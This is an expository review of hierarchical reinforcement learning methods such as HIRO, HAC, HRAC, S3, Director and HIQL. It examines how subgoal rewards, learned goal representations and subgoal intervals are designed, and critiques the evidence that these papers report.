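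The bonus and the penalty lead the agent to explore differently. The agents in this study keep their value estimates in a table initialized to zero. With the bonus, all actions look equally good until the first success, so the agent wanders at random. With the penalty, the estimates for actions it has tried fall below zero, so the agent turns to actions it hasn't tried. de Vries and colleagues compare this to count-based exploration, which deliberately steers an agent towards states it has rarely visited. They used the bonus because they wanted to study how hierarchies pass rewards back in time without this side effect.

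Their ablation tested each of the two rewards both when the higher levels could pick any square as a subgoal and when they could pick only squares within reach. The agents used a one-step learning rule, as in HAC, and had different numbers of levels. The gridworlds ranged from open grids to mazes, and each level had three steps to reach its subgoal. The team ran every configuration with 200 random seeds and counted the steps the trained policy needed to reach the goal over the first 50 training episodes.

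The paper shows the results as violin plots and gives no averages or differences for the two rewards. It concludes only that the results support the choices made for the main experiments. The ablation addresses the right question with an unusually large number of seeds, but the size of the effect remains unclear.

The main experiments, all with the bonus, measured how many steps agents took to find the goal for the first time. On an open 20×20 grid, a flat agent with the one-step rule took 2,746 steps on average, an agent with two levels took 5,188, and one with three levels took 6,996. The lower levels had quickly become good at reaching subgoals while the top level was still choosing them at random, so the agent travelled efficiently to places that didn't help it find the goal. But in the 10×10 maze, the agent with four levels took 1,471 steps, fewer than the flat agent's 2,149. Differences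 this large before any learning from the task reward suggest that a reward's effect on exploration could easily matter, even if the reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

The choice between a bonus and a penalty is more like an ordinary hyperparameter than the choice between distance and a threshold, because it mainly affects how the agent reaches a good policy. In the wall example, choosing between distance and a threshold changes which policy is best.

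### Relabelling old subgoals in HIRO

Even with a suitable reward, the two levels can get out of step. Suppose the higher level once asked for five units of travel and the ant managed two. After more practice, the ant would manage five, so the old record now gives a false picture of what that subgoal does. HIRO learns from stored experience, which means that it keeps using such records. Its correction changes the subgoal in each one:

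1. Take a stored stretch of c steps, with the states, the primitive actions and the original subgoal.
2. Collect ten candidate subgoals: the original, the change in position that the ant actually achieved, and eight random draws centred on that change.
3. For each candidate, run the current lower level on the stored states and add up the squared differences between its actions and the stored ones.
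4. Replace the original subgoal with the candidate that has the smallest total.

The higher level then trains on the new subgoal and the old environment rewards. In effect, the correction searches for the subgoal that would make the current lower level act as the earlier version did.

Testing every possible subgoal is impractical, so the designer decides which ones to try. Nachum and colleagues say they favour candidates they believe are "appropriate given our knowledge of the problem". Nine of the ten candidates are at or around the place the ant reached, which is sensible if the lower level usually gets near its subgoal. That assumption is about how such agents behave and doesn't depend on the layout of a maze. The designer also sets the number of candidates and the spread of the random draws.

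Nachum and colleagues found that HIRO "can do quite well" without the correction, but that the correction helped significantly on the harder push and fall tasks. In Ant Gather, where the ant collects apples and avoids bombs, they got better results by training the lower level for 2 million steps in advance and then freezing it. A frozen lower level can't make old records misleading, so they took this result as a sign that the correction was still imperfect. They also tried importance weighting, which leaves the subgoals unchanged and gives more weight to records that the current lower level would be likely to reproduce. This method is unbiased in theory, but the weights varied too much for it to work well.

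Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout*, point out a flaw in how HIRO compares candidate goals. HIRO tests each candidate on the stored states, although the current lower level might have reached different states after its first action. Their method learns a model of how the environment changes and uses it to simulate where the current lower level would go. It also softens the relabelling to limit the influence of outliers. Both changes add parts that somebody has to configure.

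### Testing subgoals in HAC

HAC does not need to search through candidate subgoals, because its hindsight actions replace a missed subgoal with the state the lower level reached. Wang and colleagues object that the new subgoal fits the lower level that produced the record, which may differ from the current lower level.

Replacing missed subgoals also prevents the higher level from learning which subgoals are too hard for the lower level, so HAC sometimes tests its subgoals. During a test, it turns off its usual exploration noise so that a miss reflects what the lower level can do. If the lower level misses, the higher level receives a reward of −T for that subgoal, and the algorithm ignores anything that happens afterwards when it computes the subgoal's value.

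The time limit determines the size of the penalty. The higher level can set at most T subgoals and normally receives a reward of −1 for each, so the slowest acceptable plan scores about −T. If the penalty were smaller, an unreachable subgoal could score better than a slow plan that works. The testing rate is therefore the only new constant, apart from the amount of exploration noise.

It is hard to say how much the penalty helps. Levy and colleagues report that the higher level began to propose more conservative subgoals, as intended, but the February 2018 version of their paper includes no comparison run without the penalty and gives no values for the testing rate or the success threshold. It does compare the complete system with a single policy that also uses hindsight, on five tasks with 7 to 10 runs each. Agents with one or two levels of subgoals learned much faster on all five tasks,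 many of which the single policy never solved consistently. This is good evidence for HAC as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty rather than from the relabelling or the shorter time limits.

### Keeping subgoals within reach in HRAC

HRAC (hierarchical reinforcement learning with a k-step adjacency constraint), by Zhang and colleagues, discourages unreachable subgoals before the lower level attempts them. Kim, Seo and Shin (2021), in *Landmark-Guided Subgoal Generation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works. The agent records which pairs of states have occurred within k steps of each other on its past paths. It then trains a network ψ to place points from the goal space on a kind of map. Points within k steps of each other should be at most ε apart on this map, and other points at least ε + δ apart. When the higher level proposes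 a subgoal g in state s, its training loss increases by

η · max(‖ψ(f(s)) − ψ(g)‖₂ − ε, 0)

The extra loss is zero for a subgoal that seems reachable and grows as the subgoal gets further out of range. The designer sets k, the map distance ε, the margin δ and the weight η.

Because HRAC learns its map from experience, it can account for walls that a straight-line distance would ignore. De Vries and colleagues applied a cruder version of this idea in their gridworlds by manually limiting subgoals to squares within a given number of moves. They call this an ad hoc detail because it requires knowing how the agent moves or making an assumption about the geometry. HRAC removes that requirement but adds four constants, which seems worthwhile if they need little tuning.

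Reachable subgoals aren't necessarily useful, however. Kim and colleagues argue that HRAC treats all reachable subgoals alike, including those that lead back to familiar places. Their system, HIGL, picks landmarks from states the agent has visited, preferring ones that are spread out or unusual, and plans a route through them. It then encourages the higher level to set subgoals close to a point on the way to the first landmark. Averaged over four runs in a U-shaped ant maze with a sparse reward, HIGL reached the target in 65.1% of attempts after a million steps, compared with 17.6% for HRAC. Training took 13 hours, compared with 6 for HRAC.

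HIGL has its own constants, including the number of landmarks and the distance from the ant to the point that guides the next subgoal. In the ablation, a distance of 4 hurt performance because it put subgoals out of reach, while a small value left them too close to the ant to benefit from the landmark. Changing k made less difference, and HIGL still outperformed HRAC, although k = 20 was too large. Kim and colleagues also set the guiding distance to zero for the first 60,000 steps, when the agent's distance estimates were too poor for planning. Wang and colleagues later argued that HIGL's single loss doesn't guarantee reachable subgoals, because it only pulls them towards the landmark. They split it into separately weighted terms for reachability and the landmark.

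### Preferring predictable subgoals in S3

*S3*, from July 2026, is based on the observation that two subgoals can both be reachable while one is much more reliable. In its example, a robot might squeeze through a narrow doorway, but it will almost certainly get to a nearby hallway junction. S3 changes only the higher level's reward, so the lower level keeps HIRO's distance formula.

While both levels learn, S3 also trains a network on records of the starting state, the subgoal and the state c steps later. The network predicts where the robot will end up, as a mixture of K bell-shaped distributions. A mixture can represent a push that either clears the path or jams the block, where a single average would describe neither outcome. S3 adds up the variances of the predicted end state over all its dimensions and multiplies the total by a weight β. The result is the charge for choosing that subgoal.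 In the paper's pseudocode, the higher level's reward for each stretch of c steps is

environment reward − charge for this subgoal + charge for the previous subgoal

Over an episode, with β fixed, all the charges cancel except the last. The paper uses this kind of reward, known as potential-based shaping, because in theory it speeds up learning without changing the best policy. This property is in some tension with the paper's description of S3 as risk-averse. If the best policy stays the same, S3 can make the agent more cautious while it learns but can't give it a lasting preference for safe subgoals.

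The designer chooses β, K, the subgoal interval (10 steps) and the measure of uncertainty. The paper lists several possible measures besides the total variance. It says the team tuned β to be strong enough to guide learning but weaker than the environment reward. The main text gives no value for β or K.

The team tested S3 by adding it to HRAC and comparing the combination with HRAC alone and with HIRO. The table gives success rates after 5 million steps, averaged over five seeds, with standard errors.

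| Task | S3 | HRAC | HIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37.4% ± 5.4 | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 5.9% ± 5.9 |
| Ant Push | 18.6% ± 10.7 | 18.0% ± 18.0 | 13.4% ± 10.1 |
| Ant Maze | 82.7% ± 2.4 | 83.2% ± 3.9 | 79.0% ± 6.7 |

S3 is clearly better only on Ant Fall, where the ant must push a block into a gap and cross it. A small error can make the task impossible, so a preference for predictable outcomes makes sense. The paper also describes S3 as better on Ant Push, but the difference is far smaller than the standard errors. HRAC's average of 18.0% equals its standard error, as would happen if one of five runs succeeded about 90% of the time and the other four never did. With so few runs, one lucky seed can determine which method ranks higher.

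The baseline results also call for some caution. Nachum and colleagues had reported 66% for HIRO on Ant Fall and 92% on Ant Push, both well above the best results in this table. They trained for up to 10 million steps, twice as long as in the *S3* test. The original tasks also reward the ant at every step, while the *S3* paper describes its rewards as typically sparse. These differences may account for much of the gap. S3 seems to help on Ant Fall in its own test, but that test doesn't show that it outperforms HIRO at its best. The table also gives little evidence that HRAC outperforms HIRO, although HRAC's designers may have tuned it for different conditions.

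### Whether the constants carry across tasks

Defenders of learned hierarchies can reply that these formulas are generic, since neither a distance to the subgoal nor a penalty for missing it is specific to mazes or blocks. Nachum and colleagues make this argument for HIRO, saying that its generic reward avoids the need to design separate rewards or a collection of training tasks. If an engineer can choose the constants once and reuse them, the effort per task soon becomes small.

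The number of settings that each team changed between tasks gives a rough test of this reply.

| System | Tasks | Settings shared between tasks | Settings that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | Four, all with the same ant | Reward formula, ranges, ten candidates, training parameters | None listed among the agent's settings |
| HAC | Five, with pendulums, a cart and two kinds of arm | Form of the reward and of the penalty | Variables in the subgoal |
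| HIGL | Several mazes and two robot-arm tasks | Form of the losses; 20 landmarks of each kind in most tasks | Landmarks (40 of each kind in the largest maze), variables in the subgoal, offsets or absolute positions |
| S3 | Three, all with an ant | Form of the charge, subgoal interval | Not stated for β and K |

HIRO supports the reply best, since its appendix lists one set of training parameters for all four tasks. But all four use the same robot, so they don't test whether the same ranges and reward scale would suit a different body. HIGL was tried on more varied tasks and needed more changes. It uses two position variables in the mazes, three for an arm that reaches for a target, and six for an arm that pushes an object. Its subgoals are offsets in the mazes and absolute positions for the arms.

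Most of the reported changes are to the goal space, not to the constants in the reward formulas. This partly supports the reply, because nobody had to invent a new kind of reward for each task. However, changing the goal space also changes the reward the lower level receives, even if the formula stays the same.

HAC's two pendulum tasks show how the choice of subgoal variables can change the lower level's reward. In the first task, the pendulum only has to swing up to its highest point, and Levy and colleagues define subgoals by position alone. In the second, it has to balance there, and they add its angular velocity. A pendulum that swings through the right position at high speed reaches its subgoal in the first task, but in the second it misses a subgoal that requires it to be nearly still, and the same formula gives it a reward of −1.

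## Whether learning the goal representation removes the choice

Levy and colleagues could choose different subgoal variables for their two pendulum tasks because they knew what each task needed. Learning a goal representation f should spare the engineer this step, but someone still has to decide what f should preserve. In *Near-Optimal Representation Learning* (2018), Nachum and colleagues worked out how much reward an agent can lose by using a poor representation, then trained f to keep that amount small.

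### The cost of a goal representation

Once f, the distance D and the subgoal interval c are in place, each subgoal g in a state s leads to one best lower-level behaviour: the one that stays closest to g over the next c steps. Nachum and colleagues write this behaviour as Ψ(s, g). The higher level can't obtain a behaviour that no subgoal produces, so they compare two ideal agents. One can pick any c-step behaviour at all, while the other can pick only behaviours that some subgoal produces. The sub-optimality of Ψ is the largest gap between their values in any state:

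SubOpt(Ψ) = sup over s of [V*(s) − V_hier(s)]

If f kept only the ant's x coordinate, for example, no subgoal could send the ant north, and the gap would be large in a corridor that turns north. The gap would be zero if every behaviour had a subgoal that produced it, even if f discarded most of the observation.

Theorem 1 covers the simplest case, c = 1, where a behaviour is a single action. It assumes that for every action a in every state s there is a subgoal φ(s, a) that makes the lower level do something with nearly the same effect. The yardstick for "nearly" is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, which runs from 0 to 1. If the total variation between the two next-state distributions never exceeds ε, then

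SubOpt(Ψ) ≤ C · ε, where C = 2γRmax/(1 − γ)²

and Rmax is the largest absolute reward. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice. Small mismatches at each step push the two agents' paths further apart over the whole horizon, and the resulting differences in reward then add up over the same horizon.

With HIRO's discount of γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, the constant is 2 × 0.99 × 100 × 100 = 19,800. Values in such a task lie between −100 and 100, so the values of two policies can differ by at most 200. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below 200/19,800, or about 0.01. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change this threshold, which equals (1 − γ)/γ for any Rmax.

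Nachum and colleagues also prove a version for longer subgoal intervals, in which ε is a weighted average of the mismatch over c steps. The bound's constant is 2γRmax/((1 − γ)(1 − γᶜ)). For c = 10 this is about 2,071, and the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.097. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because small differences between two behaviours at each step can accumulate over ten steps.

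Total variation is also a strict measure for a simulated robot. If the simulator is deterministic, two actions that leave the ant a millimetre apart lead to different states, so the total variation between their next-state distributions is 1. An ε below 0.01 then requires reproducing every action's effect exactly. The theorem is less useful as a guarantee about any trained ant than as a guide to what f should preserve, which is the differences between the places the agent's actions can take it.

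### From the bound to a training objective

To turn the bound into something a network can learn, Nachum and colleagues train f together with a second network, φ, which predicts where in the goal space a sequence of actions will lead. One update works as follows:

1. Draw a state s from the agent's memory, along with the c actions that followed it.
2. Compute φ(s, actions), which is f(s) plus a learned offset.
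3. Pull f(s′) towards this point, where s′ is a state that the agent actually reached within those c steps.
4. Push f(s̃) away from the same point, where s̃ is a state drawn at random from memory.

For each later state s′, the loss is

D(f(s′), φ) + log of the average of exp(−D(f(s̃), φ)) over random states s̃

and the sum over the c steps gives by far the most weight to the last one. The formula has no term for the environment reward and doesn't mention coordinates. It favours numbers that the agent's actions make predictable and that distinguish the outcome from a random memory. An ant's position probably fits both descriptions. A few steps of walking move it only a short way, whereas a random memory usually comes from elsewhere in the maze. Its joint angles recur with every stride, so they are a poor way to tell one memory from another.

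The theory requires the error to be small even for the worst state and behaviour, but training minimises an average over states the agent has visited. To keep φ simple, the team also represents each behaviour by a fixed sequence of actions, although a real lower level reacts to what happens along the way. The theorem adds two terms to the lower level's reward that compare how common a state is in memory with how likely the current behaviour was to reach it. These probabilities are unknown, so the team estimates them with f and φ.

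### The comparison with x and y

The experiments tested how close the learned representation could come to an oracle goal space consisting of the agent's x and y coordinates. The other baselines were a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing the observation; Embed to Control, which learns a space where actions have roughly linear effects; end-to-end training, in which f learns only from the task's reward; and the whole raw observation. Each agent trained for 10 million steps while learning its representation, and the curves show the median of ten trials.

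Except in the easy mazes, which use a point mass instead of the ant, only the new objective performed nearly as well as the oracle, and most baselines made no progress. Nachum and colleagues think the autoencoder failed because it had to reconstruct everything, including readings that vary a lot but matter little. Tuning its compression did not fix the problem. The shaded bands around the medians run from the 30th to the 70th percentile, so they leave out roughly the three best and three worst runs. A method that failed completely in two runs out of ten would therefore look much like one that never failed.

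HIRO's original goal space, with its hand-picked positional readings, did about as well as the oracle when the ant could observe its own coordinates. In those tasks, learning the representation avoided a manual choice but didn't improve the result. The learned representation had an advantage when the team set x and y to zero in the observation and added a five-by-five-pixel image of the surroundings. The image is a top-down view centred on the ant, with separate channels for walls, movable blocks and chasms, and each pixel is as wide as the corridor. HIRO did much worse with this input, while the learned representation still traced out the shape of the corridor.

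This is good evidence that f can compute position without being given it directly. The picture helps a lot, though, because it is a small map that somebody designed, with a fixed viewpoint. Where a wall straddles two pixels, the shading also reveals the ant's location within a pixel.

Two further checks suggest that f had not adapted only to one maze or one reward. First, the team trained f on data from a higher level that picked subgoals at random, and the plot of the learned space still resembled the x,y path. Second, they froze an f trained in the ant maze and used it in a reflected maze and in Ant Push, where new policies learned well with it.

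The block maze is the most interesting test because f could sensibly represent either the ant's position or the block's. The ant must push a small block through the corridor, and the reward depends on the block's distance from the target. The observation includes x and y for both the ant and the block, but f can output only two numbers. Nachum and colleagues took a successful run, altered either the ant's or the block's coordinates in the observation, and measured how much the output of f changed. Early in the episode f was sensitive to both, but overall it was much more sensitive to the block's coordinates.

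They point out that this suits the task, since the block determines the reward. But the objective for f doesn't include the reward, so the reward can have affected f only indirectly, because a policy that earns reward pushes the block around and f trains on the resulting memories. Repeating the block test with random subgoals would show how much of the emphasis on the block came from the reward, but the random-data check covered only the ant maze.

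### The settings around the 2018 representation

Nachum and colleagues set the goal space to two dimensions for every task. They also chose the distance function (a Huber function, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones), a range of ±10 for each number in a subgoal, a standard deviation of 5 for the higher level's exploration, and the subgoal interval. Replacing the distance function with a dot product hurt performance, although several other distance-based objectives may work about as well.

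Two dimensions are a natural choice for a plot and match the number of coordinates in a maze. They let f keep only two numbers, and the most useful pair in a maze is x and y. With four dimensions, f could have kept both the ant's position and the block's instead of having to choose between them. With one, it would have lost a direction of travel. Setting the dimension specifies much less than listing the coordinates would, because it doesn't name any variable, but a designer who sets it correctly has already judged how many things a subgoal needs to specify.

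The designer also fixes the range of goals before training, which is easier to overlook. In HIRO, a range of ±10 meant up to ten units of travel in either direction. In a learned space, the units depend on training, so nobody can know in advance how far the ant has to walk to cover a distance of 10. Training has to produce a space whose scale suits the chosen range.

### Keeping the learned space still

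A representation that changes during training creates a difficulty that x and y never pose, because a subgoal that meant "go up" an hour ago may now mean "go right". Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning*, addressed it with a system called HESS. They took their basic objective from an earlier method, LESSON:

loss = ‖f(sₜ) − f(sₜ₊₁)‖ + max(0, δ − ‖f(sₜ) − f(sₜ₊c)‖)

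The first term draws consecutive states together, and the second pushes apart states separated by c steps until the distance between them is at least δ. HESS adds a penalty for moving points that already fit this objective well. Before each update, it ranks the stored examples by loss and holds the 30% with the lowest loss near their old positions.

In the image version of the ant maze, the early part of the corridor hardly moved on HESS's map after 250,000 steps, but without the penalty the whole map kept shifting. The penalty helped most with image observations and less when the observations included the ant's coordinates.

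HESS also needed a way to find distant rewards, because Li and colleagues fixed the start and target and gave a reward only within 1.5 units of the target. Its higher level explores rarely visited parts of the learned space if the lower level has made progress in that direction before. HESS beat every baseline over five runs per task. One of those baselines, LESSON, has a similar goal space but lacks this kind of exploration, so a good representation was not enough on these tasks.

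Li and colleagues used one set of parameters for all their tasks, which covered two kinds of robot and a point mass. The set included a two-dimensional goal space, a limit of 20 on the distance to a subgoal, and a grid for counting visits with cells 3 units wide. They had tried several values for some of these settings, and the subgoal interval seemed to affect performance most. Updating f every 50 to 150 episodes worked, but when it was updated only every 500 episodes, the agent rarely solved the image maze.

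They ran FuN as a baseline for 70 million steps in the ant maze, and it never succeeded. They attribute this to the lack of a strong inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some solutions over others. DADS, another baseline, discovers skills by looking for predictable movements. It scored zero on every task when it had to consider the whole observation instead of just x and y. The HESS objective supplies a built-in preference without specifying a coordinate.

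### Goals as regions, and goals on a graph

Zadem, Mover and Nguyen (2023), in *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Reachability Analysis*, did not use distances. In their system, GARA, a subgoal is a region of the state space. GARA starts with a few large regions and checks whether the agent reaches region B when the lower level heads there from region A for k steps. It keeps A whole if all or none of the starting points in A lead into B. Otherwise, it splits A and checks the halves again. A network predicts where the agent will end up, and a verification tool computes the network's output for a whole region at once, so GARA doesn't have to test each point.

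Zadem and colleagues tested GARA on a U-shaped maze with a reward only at the exit, averaging over 20 runs. It approached the success rate of an agent with a handcrafted set of regions, while HIRO didn't learn the task in the same time. Each region GARA learned is a box in x and y, in some cases limited to one direction of velocity. The regions are readable largely because the inputs are just the position and velocity of a moving point. GARA learned where to draw the boundaries and when velocity mattered, which is more than choosing a weight, but it didn't have to find those variables in an image or among an ant's joints. The designer also sets k. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) describes STAR, a three-level method that also splits regions by reachability, and claims a bound on its sub-optimality after a finite number of splits.

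*Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations*, from November 2025, builds a graph instead. Its method, G4RL, stores up to 200 states as nodes and strengthens the link between two nodes each time the agent moves between them. An encoder then learns a space in which the dot product of two points predicts the strength of their link. G4RL adds this measure of closeness, which accounts for walls, to the rewards of both levels with a weight of 0.1. The higher level still sets its subgoals in the goal space of whatever method G4RL extends.

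Averaged over 20 runs, G4RL improved all four hierarchical methods that the team extended, including HIRO and HESS. It took about twice the computing time before the team introduced shortcuts. The nodes contain only "a subset of raw state dimensions that contains spatial information", such as coordinates and joint angles, which the team selected. So a person picks the spatial variables, and the method then learns how they connect. In the image versions, the nodes hold images, which are compared pixel by pixel.

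G4RL's links have no direction, which assumes the agent can usually go back the way it came. This assumption fails when an ant jams a block in a corridor, yet G4RL still helped in Ant Push and Ant Fall. The two reward weights and the threshold for adding a node need careful tuning, according to the paper. The team kept both weights the same across tasks but used a threshold of 0.1 for the ant maze and 0.2 elsewhere.

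### Director's discrete codes

The systems so far all faced mazes or short obstacle courses. Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, tested theirs, Director, much more widely. Director first learns a world model, a network that compresses what the agent has seen into a state of 1,024 numbers and predicts how that state will change. Asking the higher level for 1,024 numbers would be impractical in hard tasks, so a second network compresses each state into a code with eight slots and eight possible symbols per slot. The higher level picks one of the 8⁸ codes, or about 17 million, every eight steps. Director decodes it into a full model state g, and the lower level earns

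r = (g/m) · (s′/m), where m is the larger of ‖g‖ and ‖s′‖

which is highest when the new state s′ matches g in both direction and length.

Director used the same hyperparameters for the ant mazes, 55 Atari games, 20 simulated control tasks, 3D navigation levels and Crafter, a survival game. Most of the values came unchanged from DreamerV2, a flat agent whose developers had already tuned them. An interval of eight steps and a code of eight symbols can't have encoded the layout of a particular maze if they also had to work for Pong.

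The subgoals changed with the task even though the settings did not. When Hafner and colleagues decoded the higher level's subgoals into images, the images showed a higher score on the scoreboard in Pong, more wood and stone in the inventory display in Crafter, and a forward-leaning pose for a walking robot. No engineer had listed scores, inventories or poses as possible goals.

The ant in Director's mazes has a camera on its body and senses its own joints, but it has no coordinates or map. It receives a reward only while it touches the target. Over five seeds, Director learned to reach the target in all four mazes, while flat DreamerV2 succeeded only in the smallest. But the designers gave the walls different colours to help the ant locate itself. The colours are part of the environment, so a list of the agent's settings wouldn't include them.

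In ablations, Director without the discrete codes still worked surprisingly well on some tasks but failed where rewards were sparser. Without the higher level's bonus for novel states, it failed in the ant maze, and adding a bonus for the lower level made the ant's legs move too chaotically. Rewarding the lower level by straight-line distance worked substantially worse than any of three rewards based on dot products. Hafner and colleagues suspect that with a dot product, the lower level can ignore whichever of the 1,024 numbers are zero in the goal, whereas with a distance it would have to match the zeros.

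With the 2018 representation, a dot-product reward hurt performance, while a distance-based reward worked. An autoencoder also did poorly in the 2018 experiments, but Director succeeds with a world model trained to reconstruct images. How well an objective or reward form works seems to depend on the rest of the system, so a designer who borrows one from a paper may have to borrow the rest too. Hafner and colleagues leave the question of why Director works so well to future work. They also found that Director fully matched DreamerV2 on the standard benchmarks only when the lower level also received some of the task's reward.

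| System | What training preserves | What people still choose | Settings across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 representation | Where the next c actions lead | Two dimensions, Huber distance, range of ±10, c | One list of training details |
| HESS | Consecutive states close, states c steps apart separated | Two dimensions, margin δ, subgoal radius, update schedule, c | The same for all tasks |
| GARA | Whether one region leads reliably to another | State variables, number of steps k | One maze |
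| Director | What the camera sees and how it will change | Code size, reward form, novelty bonus, interval | The same in every domain |
| G4RL | Which states follow one another | Spatial variables, node threshold, two reward weights | Node threshold differs |

### Recovering x and y on tasks about x and y

The 2018 results are evidence against the claim that learned hierarchies only hide a hand-written goal space. The learned representation f recovered position from a coarse picture and from random behaviour, without being given a list of variables. It also transferred to another maze, and it gave more weight to the block when the task depended on it. An engineer would have had to know about the block in advance and rewrite the goal space for it.

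It is less clear that f would have found the right variables on a different kind of task. Nachum and colleagues judged the learned spaces by how much their plots resembled the x,y path, and the agents by how closely they approached the x,y oracle's performance. The maze also scores only position, so an objective that always favoured position would do as well on these tests as one that adapted to the task. HESS's targets are all places too, even for its second robot, which has to get past a hurdle or up a hill.

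There are signs of such a built-in preference. *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* reports that the 2018 method stopped working when the ant's readings were rescaled. The HESS objective favors features that change slowly. After 50 steps of walking, an ant's legs may be back where they started but its body has moved on, so separating states that are c steps apart mostly means separating different places. It is reasonable to assume that good goals change slowly when the task is getting around a maze. When a robot is balancing a pole, however, the tilt that matters changes within a few steps, and the same assumption could well lead training to neglect it.

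The block maze is some evidence of real adaptation, although both candidates for the goal variables there are positions. Director is stronger evidence, because its team scored it on the tasks themselves and its subgoals range from scoreboards to postures. For Director, learning seems to remove the choice of goal variables. The results for the two-dimensional maze representations show that a general objective can find x and y, but not what it finds when other goal variables are needed.

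### When the objective keeps the wrong thing

Learning subgoal codes by training a value function is popular, but it can discard information that the lower level needs. HIQL, a hierarchical method that learns from recorded data, gets its codes this way, and *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) follows the same design. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the risk with an agent that can step left or right along a line of whole numbers. The value of a goal depends only on its distance from the agent, so a code that stores only the distance predicts every value perfectly. But the goals one step to the left and one step to the right then share a code, so the lower level can't use it to determine which way to step.

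Hyeon and colleagues call a code action-sufficient if the lower level, given the state and the code, would learn nothing more about the best action from the full goal. In symbols, I(A; G | S, Z) = 0, where A is the best action, G the goal, S the state, Z the code and I the mutual information. They prove that a code can predict values exactly without meeting this condition. The 2018 theorem has a requirement in the other direction, that every useful action must have a goal that produces it. A goal space could meet that requirement and still be hard to learn. A code that merges left and right meets neither condition.

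They tested whether this happens in practice on the cube tasks from OGBench. They gave two lower levels perfect subgoals from an oracle planner, so that the higher level's mistakes couldn't affect the comparison. One lower level used codes learned with the value function, and the other used codes learned together with its own policy. The second succeeded far more often, even though the value estimates rose reliably along the way to the goal. Across OGBench, codes learned with the policy consistently did better, particularly on the hard tasks.

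The fix is still an objective chosen by a person, but it is general because nothing in it refers to cubes. Other choices remain specific to a type of task. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lets the policies influence how the subgoal codes develop, and its appendix reports turning this influence on for maze tasks, where it slightly improved performance.

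## How long each subgoal lasts

Director's higher level picks a new subgoal every eight steps. Its designers set this subgoal interval, c, before training. The interval determines how many decisions the higher level makes in an episode and how long it can take to react to events. Less obviously, it also changes the higher level's objective.

### What a fixed interval does to learning

In a 500-step episode, a higher level that sets a subgoal every 10 steps makes 50 decisions instead of 500, which makes it easier to assign credit for a late reward. But it also has less data to learn from, because it records only one decision and its result every 10 steps. Ten million steps yield a million records at an interval of 10 steps and 400,000 at an interval of 25.

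A fixed interval also delays the response to events. Suppose the higher level chooses a subgoal every ten steps, and a door closes at a random step. The higher level has to wait between 0 and 9 steps to respond, or 4.5 on average. Until then, the lower level can react only by pursuing the old subgoal in another way.

The subgoal interval affects the objective through the discount factor, γ. An agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is a common measure of how far ahead it looks, and it equals 100 decisions at γ = 0.99. If the higher level discounts once per decision, as HIRO's does, those 100 decisions cover 1,000 environment steps when each subgoal lasts 10 steps and 2,500 when each lasts 25.

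| Interval | Decisions in 500 steps | Average wait | Effective horizon in steps | Weight of a reward 500 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 100 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 50 | 4.5 | 1,000 | 61% |
| 25 | 20 | 12 | 2,500 | 82% |
| 50 | 10 | 24.5 | 5,000 | 90% |

The best behaviour can change as a result. Suppose the agent can choose between a reward of 10 now and 11.5 in 200 steps. At an interval of 10 steps, the later reward is 20 decisions away and worth 11.5 × 0.99²⁰, or 9.4, so the agent should take the reward of 10 now. At an interval of 25 steps, the later reward is only 8 decisions away and worth 10.6, so the agent should wait.

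Anyone who tries several intervals with the same discount is therefore comparing agents that differ in their objectives as well as their learning speeds. To keep a horizon of 1,000 steps at an interval of 25, the designer would have to lower the discount to 0.975, which gives 40 decisions of 25 steps each.

### Subgoals k steps ahead in HIQL

Looking further ahead can also help an agent cope with errors in its value estimates. Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*, developed this argument for agents that learn from recordings instead of acting in the environment during training. HIQL's reward is −1 for every step before the agent reaches its goal, so the value V(s, g) reflects how many steps separate state s from goal g. One learned V trains both levels:

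1. For each recorded state, training takes the state k steps later in the same recording as a possible subgoal. The more this later state improves V for the final goal, the more strongly the higher level learns to propose it.
2. The lower level takes the same later state as its goal and learns to favour the recorded actions that improve V for that goal.

Park and colleagues explain the benefit with an agent that moves one unit left or right along a line. Its goal is T steps away, and each value estimate has a random error proportional to the distance it describes, with σ setting the size of the error. A flat agent compares the values one step to either side. The true values differ by only 2, but the errors grow with T, so the agent moves the wrong way with probability

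Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. HIQL's higher level compares points k steps to either side, whose true values differ by 2k, and its lower level only has to judge a goal k steps away. The probability of a wrong move is then at most

Φ(−√2 / (σ√((T/k)² + 1))) + Φ(−√2 / (σ√(k² + 1)))

With T = 100 and σ = 0.1, the flat agent errs 44% of the time. The bound on the hierarchy's error rate is 24% at k = 5, 16% at k = 10, 29% at k = 25 and 39% at k = 50. When k is small, the higher level faces almost the same problem as the flat agent, and when k is large, the lower level does. The best k depends on the distance T and the noise σ, which a designer rarely knows in advance. If σ is 1, the bound at k = 10 rises to 89% and no longer shows an advantage over the flat agent. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which Park and colleagues acknowledge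 may not hold for a smooth neural network.

An ablation in the HIQL paper tested k = 1, 5, 15, 25, 50 and 100 on ant mazes and two robot-arm benchmarks, with eight seeds. HIQL generally did best with k between 25 and 50, and still did reasonably well outside that range unless k was 5 or less. But the paper used k = 3 for two image-based benchmarks outside the ablation, a maze game and a set of robot-arm tasks. It used 50 in the largest ant mazes and 25 everywhere else. A suitable k seems to depend on how much the agent can accomplish in one step, so the ablation's best range doesn't carry over to every environment.

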